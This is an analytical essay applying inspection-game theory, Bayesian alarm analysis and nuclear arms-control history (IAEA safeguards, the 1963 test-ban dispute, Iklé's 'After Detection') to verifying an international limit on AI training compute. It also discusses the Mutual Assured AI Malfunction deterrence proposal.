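Using several detection methods raises the probability of detection only for violations that more than one of them could detect, and the violator chooses how to violate. Suppose a state could train a forbidden model in a declared data centre, in an undeclared one, or on chips rented abroad, with detection probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%. If the routes cost the same and produce the same model, the state will rent chips. The regime's *p* is then 20%, not the average of 50%, and better inspections at the declared site would not change it. Moving some inspectors from the declared site to the rented chips would raise *p* until another route became the least likely to be detected.

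Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on sites and materials that states had declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recounts that the agency's safeguards largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme, which exploited undeclared sites and foreign suppliers. The programme's discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader access in states that accept it.

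The weakest route depends on how much a violation is worth as well as on the chance of detecting it. With Gan's payoffs, a violator gets 1.0 if caught, so a breakout worth 3.2 with a 30% chance of detection gives an average of 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 3.2 = 2.54, slightly more than the 2.5 from restraint. A smaller breakout worth 2.6, with only a 10% chance of detection, gives 2.44. Inspectors should reinforce the first route, even though they are already three times as likely to detect a violation there. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports the same pattern in models of arms control and finds that the best plan puts the most effort where cheating is most rewarding, which is also where violations concentrate.

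### Choosing when to cheat

An inspection game is a model in which an inspector with limited resources faces a violator who plans around the inspections. Avenhaus gives the example of ticket checks on public transport in Munich. All passengers would pay if everyone were checked, so the checks would bring in no fines, but nobody would need to pay if there were no checks. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Inspectors check a passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, which is 5% if the fare is 3 and the fine is 60. A passenger without a ticket then pays 3 on average, the same as the fare.

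The city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could start checking. The violator in Dresher's game has a similar advantage, because the violator can count the inspector's visits.

The smallest version of the game has two periods and one inspection, and the violator wants to cheat once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, but never one from an earlier period. The inspector gets +1 for a caught violation, −1 for a missed one and 0 if there is none, and the violator's payoff is the negative of the inspector's.

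The solution starts from the end. If the inspector has used the inspection in the first period without catching anyone, the violator can safely cheat in the second, and the inspector gets −1. If the inspection is still available, the inspector will use it in the second period, so the violator complies and the inspector gets 0. The choices in the first period therefore have these payoffs for the inspector:

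| | Violator complies | Violator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | −1 | +1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

Let *x* be the probability that the inspector checks. The inspector's average payoff is −x if the violator complies in the first period, and x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 if it cheats. The violator will pick whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two equal:

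−x = 2x − 1, so x = 1/3

Both sides of the equation are then −1/3, which is the value of the game. The same reasoning for the violator gives a 1/3 chance of cheating in the first period. The violator cheats without being caught 4/9 of the time, is caught cheating 1/9 of the time, and never cheats the other 4/9 of the time, so the inspector catches only one violation in five.

Choosing between the two periods by coin toss would be worse for the inspector. The violator would wait, and half the time it would see the inspection used in the first period and could then cheat safely in the second. This would lower the inspector's average payoff to −1/2. An unused inspection still deters cheating, so the inspector should usually save it.

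The violator's gain from watching the inspector depends on the kind of monitoring. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes visits, which the inspected party can observe, from remote surveillance, which it may be unable to observe. If the violator in Dresher's game could not tell whether the inspector had checked the first period, the inspector could choose which period to check by tossing a coin and have a 50% chance of catching a violation in either. This would raise the game's value from −1/3 to 0 without more inspections.

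von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas for any number of periods and inspections. For a violator who wants to cheat once in *n* periods, against *m* inspections, the value with Dresher's payoffs is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. With two periods and one inspection this is −1/(1 + 2), as before. Over twelve months the formulas give:

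| Inspections in 12 months | Chance of an inspection in the first month | Value to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.55 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 49% | −0.01 |

Nine inspections almost remove the incentive to cheat, even though three months go unchecked. This result depends on a penalty that makes a caught violator lose as much as a successful one gains. If discovery stopped the violation but carried no further penalty, the inspector's expected payoff with six inspections would be −0.5 instead of −0.18.

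Von Stengel also allows the violator to cheat several times, with a different reward each time. An inspector usually doesn't know what happened in the months without a visit, but the best schedule doesn't depend on guesses about it as long as the penalty for each caught violation is proportional to the reward it would have brought.

### Announcing the odds

In Dresher's game, the inspector gets the highest payoff from catching a violation. The body that runs a treaty would prefer no violation, because even a caught one means deterrence has failed. In 1966, the game theorist Michael Maschler built this preference into the game and asked what would happen if the inspector could announce a strategy and commit to it.

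Suppose the inspector gets 0 for compliance, −0.5 for a caught violation and −1 for a missed one, while the violator's payoffs stay the same. With two periods, one inspection and no announcement, the inspector still checks the first period with probability 1/3. But the violator now cheats in that period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average payoff is −2/3.

If the inspector instead commits in advance to the same 1/3 probability of inspecting in the first period, the violator's average payoff is 1/3 whether it cheats at once or waits. If the inspector sets the probability just above 1/3, waiting becomes the better choice, so the violator complies as long as the inspection is unused. It cheats only if the inspection comes in the first period, which happens about a third of the time. The inspector's average payoff improves to −1/3, and the chance of a successful violation falls from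 5/9 to 1/3.

The inspector has to be unable to back out of the inspection plan. Once the violator is certain to comply in the first period, the inspector would rather save the inspection for the second, and a violator who expected that would cheat in the first. Von Stengel describes using a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds the violator can verify, to decide when to inspect.

Commitment does not prevent cheating after the last inspection. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and leave their number open. In the two-period example, inspecting in each period independently with a probability of just over 1/2 would require only slightly more than one inspection on average. Cheating would never be worthwhile, because one inspection would not make the next less likely. However, the inspectorate would need enough staff for two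 inspections, since it would inspect in both periods about a quarter of the time.

In these games, an inspection shows for certain whether there was a violation. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) generalises them by treating inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector's measurements contain random errors, so the inspector must decide whether they are more consistent with compliance or cheating. In an ordinary statistical test the alternative hypothesis is fixed, but here the violator chooses it, for example by taking a little material many times instead of a lot at once. A stricter test catches more violations but also produces more false alarms.

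An earlier version by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) solves two models of this kind. In material accountancy, inspectors measure the material in a plant and compare it with the amount that should be there according to records of deliveries and shipments. In data verification, they remeasure some items and compare the results with the operator's reports. Both could have counterparts in a register of chips, although chips are easier to count exactly than nuclear material in a processing plant.

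### Concealment that improves

A violator can also get better at hiding. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, follows the contest between concealment and detection over ten years. Its Relative Advantage Index is the capability for concealment minus the capability for detection. The two start at 20 and 50, so the index starts at −30. The chance of detection is

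0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × index))

The 0.1 is a floor, the chance that something gives a programme away however well a state hides it. When capabilities are equal, it raises the chance of detection from 50% in the simpler version of the formula to 55%. The curve is steep in the middle, falling from 89% at an index of −5 to 21% at +5.

Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in steps. With ordinary upgrades, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. A "moonshot" programme adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and also makes the detection curve steeper. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide. In an "opportunistic" variant, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead. The chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years is then:

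| Scenario and initial doubling time of concealment | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, opportunistic | Moonshot, opportunistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI, 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot barely helps in the basic Transformative scenario because it comes too late. Concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months with ordinary upgrades and after about 17 with the moonshot. When concealment improves this quickly, the paper recommends controlling the technologies that enable it and reducing states' reasons to want nuclear weapons. When concealment improves steeply but more slowly than this, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does.

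The near-zero risk in the Limited scenario is partly due to the ten-year horizon. The paper treats detection's lead under the moonshot as permanent, but by its own formulas concealment would overtake detection after about 10.3 years without further upgrades. The paper also says that raising the floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but the formula implies a reduction of about 6%, because the greatest possible chance of escaping detection falls only from 90% to 85%.

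The largest uncertainty is whether concealment improves as fast as the scenarios assume. The scenarios base their doubling times on the spread of technologies such as 3D printing and on the pace of progress in AI models. A model that is twice as good at scientific questions doesn't necessarily make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. The paper offers the index as a way to structure analysis, not as a forecast, and it leaves out alliances, rivalries and domestic politics.

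It also leaves out most of the strategic behaviour in the detection game. In the basic version, states attempt a breakout equally often whether the chance of detection is 99% or 10%. In the opportunistic version, attempts increase mainly around an index of 40, well after the probability of detection has reached its minimum. A state with a deterrence threshold of 0.32 would have reason to cheat much sooner, at an index of about 3.

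## From an alarm to a response

In most of the inspection games above, an inspector who looks in the right place knows for certain whether there is a violation. Monitors of a compute limit would more often find something ambiguous, such as a warehouse that draws more power than its owner can explain. A government then has to judge how likely a violation is and decide whether to end an agreement that may still be working. Its rival chooses whether to comply based on what it expects the government to decide.

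### What an alarm means

Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm in 80% of cases where a state is violating an agreement (its hit rate) and in 10% of cases where the state is complying (its false-alarm rate). Before any alarm, analysts put the chance of a violation at 5%. Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would be violations, and 40 of those would set off an alarm. But 95 of the 950 cases of compliance would also set off an alarm. Of the 135 alarms, 40, or about 30%, would be caused by violations.

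Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

chance that an alarm is real = (prior × hit rate) / [prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

The prior, here 5%, is the chance of a violation as estimated before the alarm. An analyst who started from 30% would judge the same alarm 77% likely to be real, and one who started from 1% would judge it about 7% likely. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that people who disagree this way may all be reasoning correctly. In 1987 the Reagan administration published a list of twelve Soviet violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association, which supports arms control, replied to each. O'Neill classes six of these disputes as mainly about facts, such as whether a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a weapons facility.

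Better sensors would not settle all such disputes. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes mistrust (uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities) from misperception (imperfect observation of its actions). Sensors reduce misperception by improving the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but the prior depends largely on mistrust.

Whether a 30% chance is enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a government has to choose between restarting its programme, which leads to a contested race, and waiting. Restarting gives it *R* whether the alarm was real or not. Waiting gives it *S* if the rival is violating and *C* if it isn't. Restarting is better when the chance of a violation is above

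(C − R) / (C − S)

With Gan's payoffs (*T* = 3.2, *C* = 2.5, *R* = 1.0 and *S* = 0.6), this is 1.5/1.9, or about 79%. A government with these payoffs would not restart on a 30% chance. If *S* were −2, it would need only 33%, so governments that fear a breakout more would act on weaker evidence.

### False alarms in the game

The basic two-stage game has no false alarms, so a complying state always gets *C*. Now suppose that there is a probability *f* that a false alarm leads to a contested race even though both states comply. Complying is then also a gamble, with an average payoff of (1 − f)C + fR, and it pays at least as well as cheating when

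(1 − f)C + fR ≥ pR + (1 − p)T

Solving for *p* gives

p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) + f(C − R)/(T − R)

The first term is the old threshold, p*. The second is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by what a complying state loses from one, measured on the same scale. With Gan's payoffs and *f* = 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.39, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating.

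*f* covers both sides' alarms over the whole life of the agreement, so it can be larger than it first appears. If each state has a separate 10% chance of a false alarm about the other, the chance of at least one is 19%, and the threshold is about 0.45. A system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month has a 30% chance of at least one in three years. If any false alarm ended the agreement, the threshold would be about 0.53.

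These calculations assume that a government responds to every alarm. But in the first example, where the false-alarm rate is 10%, an alarm is only 30% likely to be real, and a government with Gan's payoffs would want to respond only if that likelihood were at least 79%. If the rival works this out, its 80% chance of setting off an alarm will do little to deter it.

The problem is worst when both states are certain to comply. The prior probability of cheating would then be zero and every alarm would be false, so neither state would have a reason to respond to one. Models with noisy evidence can avoid this by making states unsure of each other's motives. If a few rivals might cheat despite the risk, an alarm is still some evidence of cheating. In O'Neill's model, the observer doesn't know how much the other side would gain by cheating. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger,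 1991) also considers uncertainty about the other side's payoffs.

### Setting the alarm level

A government also chooses an alarm level, which is how much evidence it needs to raise an alarm. According to O'Neill, the US intelligence community in 1979 rated its ability to verify a treaty provision by the chance of detecting a violation, and "high confidence" meant 90% or more. O'Neill objects that any system can reach 100% if its users declare a violation on any evidence at all. He describes a system by its identification curve, which plots the chance of detecting a violation against the chance of a false alarm at every alarm level. A better system has a higher curve, while changing the alarm level only moves the user along the same curve.

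Suppose analysts combine all their evidence into a score. It averages 0 for a complying state and 2 for a violating one, and in both cases varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a 5% prior and Gan's payoffs, different alarm levels give:

| Score that triggers an alarm | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate needed to deter | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
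| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 53% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 43% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 36% | 35% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 33% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 32% | 72% |
| 3.0 | 16% | 0.1% | 32% | 86% |

An alarm level of 2 or below would deter cheating if the government always responded. Only a level near 3 produces alarms that are, on average, more than 79% likely to be real, and at that level the system misses most violations. So no level in the table both deters cheating and gives the government a reason to respond.

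The prior would not stay at 5% if the government ignored most alarms, because cheating would become worthwhile and the rival would cheat more often. The government would then have reason to take alarms more seriously, which would discourage cheating. If only the rival can cheat, these two pressures balance when the rival cheats about 17% of the time and the government responds to scores above about 2.5.

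A government would do better if it could commit itself in advance. If it were bound to respond to any score above 2.4, this rival would never cheat, and the chance of a false alarm would be under 1%. But every alarm would then be false, and the government would know this when it ended the agreement. O'Neill therefore doubts that modellers should assume such a commitment unless they can identify something that would enforce it. A treaty could enforce it by making the limit lapse automatically whenever an independent inspectorate reported a violation.

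### Why a better system can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification that would rarely produce ambiguous evidence. O'Neill uses a game to show that this is the wrong goal. In the game, an observer receives a signal of "guilty" or "innocent" and decides whether to accuse. The original system signals "guilty" for 30% of violations and 20% of cases of compliance. An improved system signals "guilty" for 76% of violations and 10% of cases of compliance.

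With the original system, the other side cheats 53% of the time, and a guilty signal means a 63% chance of a violation. With the improved system, it cheats only 12% of the time, and a guilty signal means a 50% chance, which leaves the observer as unsure as possible. The chance is lower even though the signal is stronger evidence, because the observer starts out much more confident that the other side has complied. The observer's average payoff still rises from 0.73 to 0.89, and the chance that it accuses a complying state falls from about 22% to 6%.

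A better detection system can increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, an improvement cuts the rate of false signals from 20% to 10% but raises the hit rate only from 44% to 46%. The observer responds by accusing less readily when the evidence is weak. The other side expects this caution, so cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%. Both sides are still better off because they lose fewer agreements to false accusations.

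*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) finds that states use a verification technology less often when it is better. This can happen because a better technology needs less use to reach the deterrence threshold. To reach a detection probability of 0.32, an inspector has to inspect about 64% of the time if each inspection catches 50% of violations, but only 40% of the time if it catches 80%. An inspectorate that makes fewer visits after buying better equipment has therefore not necessarily become lax.

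### Three inspections or seven

A government can also use an inspection as a second test, applied only after an alarm. In the first example, an alarm is 30% likely to be real. Suppose that a site visit confirms 90% of real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, and that its errors are independent of the sensors' errors. A positive result raises the chance of a violation to 88%, which is enough for a government with Gan's payoffs to respond. A negative result lowers it to 4%, slightly below its level before the alarm. Together the two tests detect 72% of violations and produce false alarms in 0.5% of cases. This solves the problem that no single alarm level in the table could, as long as the inspected state allows the visit.

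The United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on such a system for underground nuclear tests. Seismic data did not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so inspectors would visit the sites of some suspicious events. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and Washington asked for seven. An inspection could settle doubts about an event but could also give the visitors a chance to spy.

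An inspection quota is more useful when fewer earthquakes look suspicious. Suppose there are 50 suspicious events in a year, five of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose among them at random. Seven inspections have a 55% chance of reaching at least one test, and three have a 28% chance. If better seismology cleared 30 of the earthquakes, leaving 20 suspicious events, three inspections would have a 60% chance. Reducing false alarms could therefore have helped more than adding four inspections. Neither quota would have been much use against a single test among 50 events, since even seven inspections would have had only a 14% chance of reaching it.

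According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about what an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December 1962 that Dean had said two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only a number between eight and ten.

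Besides the number of inspections, the two sides had to agree on inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the category that most needed inspections. O'Neill traces the first game-theoretic studies of verification to this dispute, including the work of Dresher and Maschler on how an inspector should use a limited number of visits.

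### Partial responses

A government can respond to an alarm without restarting its whole programme, for example by recalling researchers, reserving chips or preparing a data centre. Suppose that these preparations lower the government's payoff by 0.05 but, if the violation is real, recover half of the 0.4 that it would lose by waiting. They are worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 0.05/0.2, or 25%, so an alarm that is 30% likely to be real justifies preparing but not restarting.

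Political scientists have studied such responses as part of tacit bargaining, in which states try to influence each other through actions instead of formal talks. *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1990) applies the idea to maintaining treaties as well as slowing arms races. An earlier article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, uses simulations to compare strategies for a state that is unsure what its rival is doing. In one strategy, "cautious reciprocity", the state answers a conciliatory move with a smaller one. If both states have been adding six units of arms each round and the rival then adds only two, the cautious state adds four. This is less risky than copying the rival exactly, but it still gives the rival some reason to continue its restraint.

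A state could respond to apparent cheating with the same caution. If it saw signs of 1,000 undeclared chips, it could bring 500 of its own out of storage while it investigated. A false alarm would then harm both sides much less than a full race would. But a rival planning a real violation would expect a weaker response at first, and might try to keep the evidence ambiguous until its breakout was complete.

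The right response also depends on what caused the ambiguity. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, by Downs, Rocke and Siverson, lists several sources of uncertainty, including deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence and problems of control. A problem of control would arise if a company trained a forbidden model without its government's knowledge. The government might welcome a private warning from its rival and shut the project down. If the rival immediately restarted its own programme instead, it would lose the chance to resolve the problem this way.

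Partial responses can also mislead the other side. A state that is reserving chips as a precaution may look much like one that is preparing a breakout, and may set off an alarm in its rival's monitoring system. Two countries can read the same act very differently. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* notes that most Americans saw the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, as consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. A state that takes precautions openly and says which finding prompted them is less likely to start a race by accident, though it may have to reveal how it made the finding.

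### After detection

Even conclusive evidence does not deter cheating if no response follows. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this argument in *After Detection* (1961), writing that a state considering cheating will think about how to escape punishment as well as detection. If a violator expects a response to only 60% of timely findings, a 50% chance of detection gives it a 30% chance of facing a response, slightly below the threshold in Gan's example.

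In his RAND memorandum *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé considered four possible consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Roberts reports in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) that Iklé thought sanctions would deter cautious violators better than adventurous ones, and would be hard to sustain if the injured country had other policies it did not want to risk.

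Iklé also doubted that restoring the military balance would be enough to deter violations. A state might conclude that it would gain if it escaped detection and be no worse off if it was caught, which he summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the detection game, restoring the balance means returning to the contested race. That is a real loss for a state that valued the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, a violator that is caught falls from 2.5 to 1.0. But if mutual restraint were worth only 1.2 to a state, it would lose almost nothing by being caught, and the deterrence threshold would be 2.0/2.2, or about 0.91. Iklé's objection therefore applies mainly to states that never gained much from the agreement.

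Punishment beyond restoration lowers the threshold. If *V* is the payoff of a violator that is caught, the general formula without false alarms is

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − V)

With *V* = 0 instead of 1.0, the threshold in Gan's example falls from 0.32 to 0.22. If the only response were sanctions that left the violator with 2.0, the threshold would rise to 0.58. Harsher punishment also makes false alarms more harmful. With a 10% chance of a false alarm, a punishment that reduced *V* to −12.5 would leave a complying state with an average of 1.0, the same as in a race, so it would have no reason to sign.

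The responding state usually bears some of the cost as well. Iklé argued that states have to show in advance that they are ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Whether restarting a race is in their interest after a finding depends on a condition that Gan derives by comparing *R* with *S*. A country gains by restarting if

(1 − p₂)χZ > c − d + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The symbols are:

- *Z*, the value of full control of the technology, and *χ*, the share of control that the country gets in a contested race
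- *Y*, the value of survival apart from control
- *c* and *d*, the costs of advancing and of pausing
- *p₁* and *p₂*, the probabilities of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do (these are not detection probabilities)

The left side is the control that the country regains by racing, multiplied by its chance of surviving to use that control. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to survival. With the values from Gan's example, the left side is (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.8 − 0.2 + (0.4 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.8. The left side is larger, so the country benefits from restarting, and a rival should expect it to restart.

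This threat becomes less credible as a race becomes more dangerous. With the other numbers unchanged, a country that discovered a violation would do better to stay paused if *p₂* were above about 53%, or if it valued survival at more than 3. In a separate simulation of AI development in Gan's paper, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 29% if one pauses for 12 months while the other continues. These figures are scenario inputs and outputs, not estimates, and Gan doesn't use them in the basic example. If *p₂* were 80% and *p₁* were 29%, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 1.11. Restarting would then be the better choice only if full control were worth more than about 11.

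Governments that think a race would probably be catastrophic have the strongest reason to agree to a pause, but they also have the weakest reason to enforce it by racing again after a violation. A violator that knew this could cheat openly. One answer is a response that adds less to the danger than a full race would, such as sanctions.

Sanctions have sometimes worked. Roberts notes that the American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with an important part in North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s. But states rarely bear the cost of sanctions over a violation that doesn't threaten them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. The accuser also has to convince other states that the violation happened. Many American allies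 lost confidence in US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to win support for its claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

The obvious sanction for breaking a limit on compute would be to withhold chips. This would hurt a state that needed imported chips for future training runs, but it would not stop a run on chips the state already had. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China without any agreement, so it has less left to withhold. It could strengthen the threat by relaxing some of these controls under an agreement and restoring them after a violation, though China would keep any chips it had bought in the meantime.

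### Attacking on imperfect intelligence

A state that lacks the resources to race a rival, and does not expect sanctions to work, may consider destroying the rival's project. An attack can stop a programme that the attacker could no longer catch up with, but the attacker cannot undo it if the intelligence was wrong.

Suppose that a state would lose 10 units from a successful breakout by its rival and 2.5 from attacking, and that an attack would stop a real project half the time. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 2.5/(0.5 × 10), or 50%. If the attack worked 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 28%. An alarm that was 30% likely to be real would then be enough to make attacking worthwhile, although in seven cases out of ten the state would be attacking a rival that had complied.

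Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) model a similar decision, in which a state must use imperfect intelligence to decide whether to attack an enemy that may be building a nuclear weapon. In their model of secret arming and preventive war, Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. Better weapons can therefore make poor intelligence more dangerous. Improving the intelligence protects both the rival that complies and the state that fears it.

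In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. This expectation would discourage states from trying. The scheme doesn't require a treaty, but each state has to be able to tell when a rival is making such a bid.

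Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected later that year that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal acknowledges. A state might miss a dangerous project or mistake an ordinary one for it. The examples above suggest how serious the second mistake could be. The proposal assumes that a breakout would be disastrous for the states left behind, and the worse they expect it to be, the less evidence they need before attacking. They need even less if they can sabotage the project covertly, because the attacker then has less to lose. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the target might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

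Writers also disagree about whether states would carry out the threat. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme, with those who consider preventive conflict over AI likely, and work by Burdette and colleagues at the other. To attack a nuclear-armed rival, a government would have to believe that advanced AI could give a decisive advantage, that the rival was close to getting it, and that the rival would use it to threaten the government's survival. If the government put the probabilities of these at 50%, 50% and 20%, each conditional on the ones before, the chance of all three would be only 5%. With the losses assumed in the earlier example, it would not attack even if it were sure the attack would work.

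Deterrence could also fail if a state were desperate to finish first. An opinion piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the first state to build artificial general intelligence wins everything, states will race to deploy unfinished systems before a rival can, and the logic of mutual assured destruction no longer holds. The piece doesn't discuss Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by name. Sabotage that reliably stopped projects before deployment might answer this objection, but a state that expected sabotage would also have a reason to hide its project, disperse its chips and hurry.

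A leading state might also prevent an attack by credibly promising restraint. In the example above, reducing the 20% belief to 10% would halve the feared risk. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argued that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* responds that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook the possibility that states could deliberately build this trust, but it also gives two reasons this would be difficult. The gains from breaking a promise might grow enormously once a state had the technology, and a government that made the promise sincerely might change its mind or lose power before having to keep it.

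## How much time detection must leave for a response

The detection probability *p* includes only findings that leave time for a response, so it depends on how quickly a violation can succeed as well as how close the monitoring is. Nuclear inspectors plan around the time a violation would take to succeed. Under an agreement to pause AI development, that time may shrink with every month the pause lasts.

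### The nuclear standard

The United States has traditionally accepted that some violations will go unnoticed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A few extra missiles, for example, would break a limit without changing the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads.

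Deciding which violations are significant also takes time. In *The START Proposal*, a study of the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, Lowenthal (1982) separates monitoring (collecting data) from verification (judging what the data mean and what response they require). Gan reports that a 1989 US government assessment of START verification distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having timely countermeasures. Suppose a violation takes 12 months to succeed and countermeasures take four. The response window *w*, which runs from the start of the violation to the last moment when a rival can still respond, is then eight months. If analysts need two months to agree on what they have seen, the first evidence has to arrive within six months of the start of the violation.

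The IAEA quantifies the same idea with three measures. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn that material into finished metal parts for a bomb, and the timeliness goal is how soon the agency aims to detect that the material is missing.

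| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

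The quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The detection time goals come from the 2001 edition, which allows longer times for states where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into bomb parts. The agency's detection goals follow this rule only loosely. A state that took plutonium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the plutonium parts about three weeks before the next one. The conversion times are cautious, since they assume that the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and made every other component of the bomb. But they leave out transport and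 assembly, so if detection took exactly as long as conversion, only the time needed for those last steps would remain for a response.

Timeliness goals apply to a state that takes a significant quantity all at once. To catch one that takes a little at a time, the IAEA checks the total over an accounting period, usually a year. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2017), a think tank in Washington, the agency gives the quantity goal more weight than the timeliness goal in its overall evaluations. A compute treaty with the same priorities might detect violations reliably, but too late to do anything about them.

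Compute also has no fixed conversion time. Turning plutonium oxide into metal takes about as long in any state with the right facilities, but the length of a training run depends on the number of chips. The run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s and 900 days on 10,000. A timeliness goal for compute would therefore depend on an estimate of how many chips a state could hide. If inspectors could rule out hidden clusters of more than 10,000 H100s, they would have over two years to find such a run and respond. If they could rule out only clusters of more than 100,000, they would have about three months.

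### From a probability to a rate

To see how a shorter window affects deterrence, Gan replaces the fixed probability *p* with a detection rate *m*, the expected number of findings per month while a violation is under way. Findings arrive at random. In a short interval of *t* months, the chance of no finding is about 1 − mt, and multiplying these chances over the whole window gives e^(−mw). The chance of at least one finding is therefore

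p = 1 − e^(−mw)

An average of one finding a year doesn't guarantee one within a year. With *m* = 1/12 and *w* = 12, *p* is 63%.

Deterrence requires *p* to be at least p*, so the chance of no finding can be at most 1 − p*:

e^(−mw) ≤ 1 − p* = (C − R)/(T − R)

Taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

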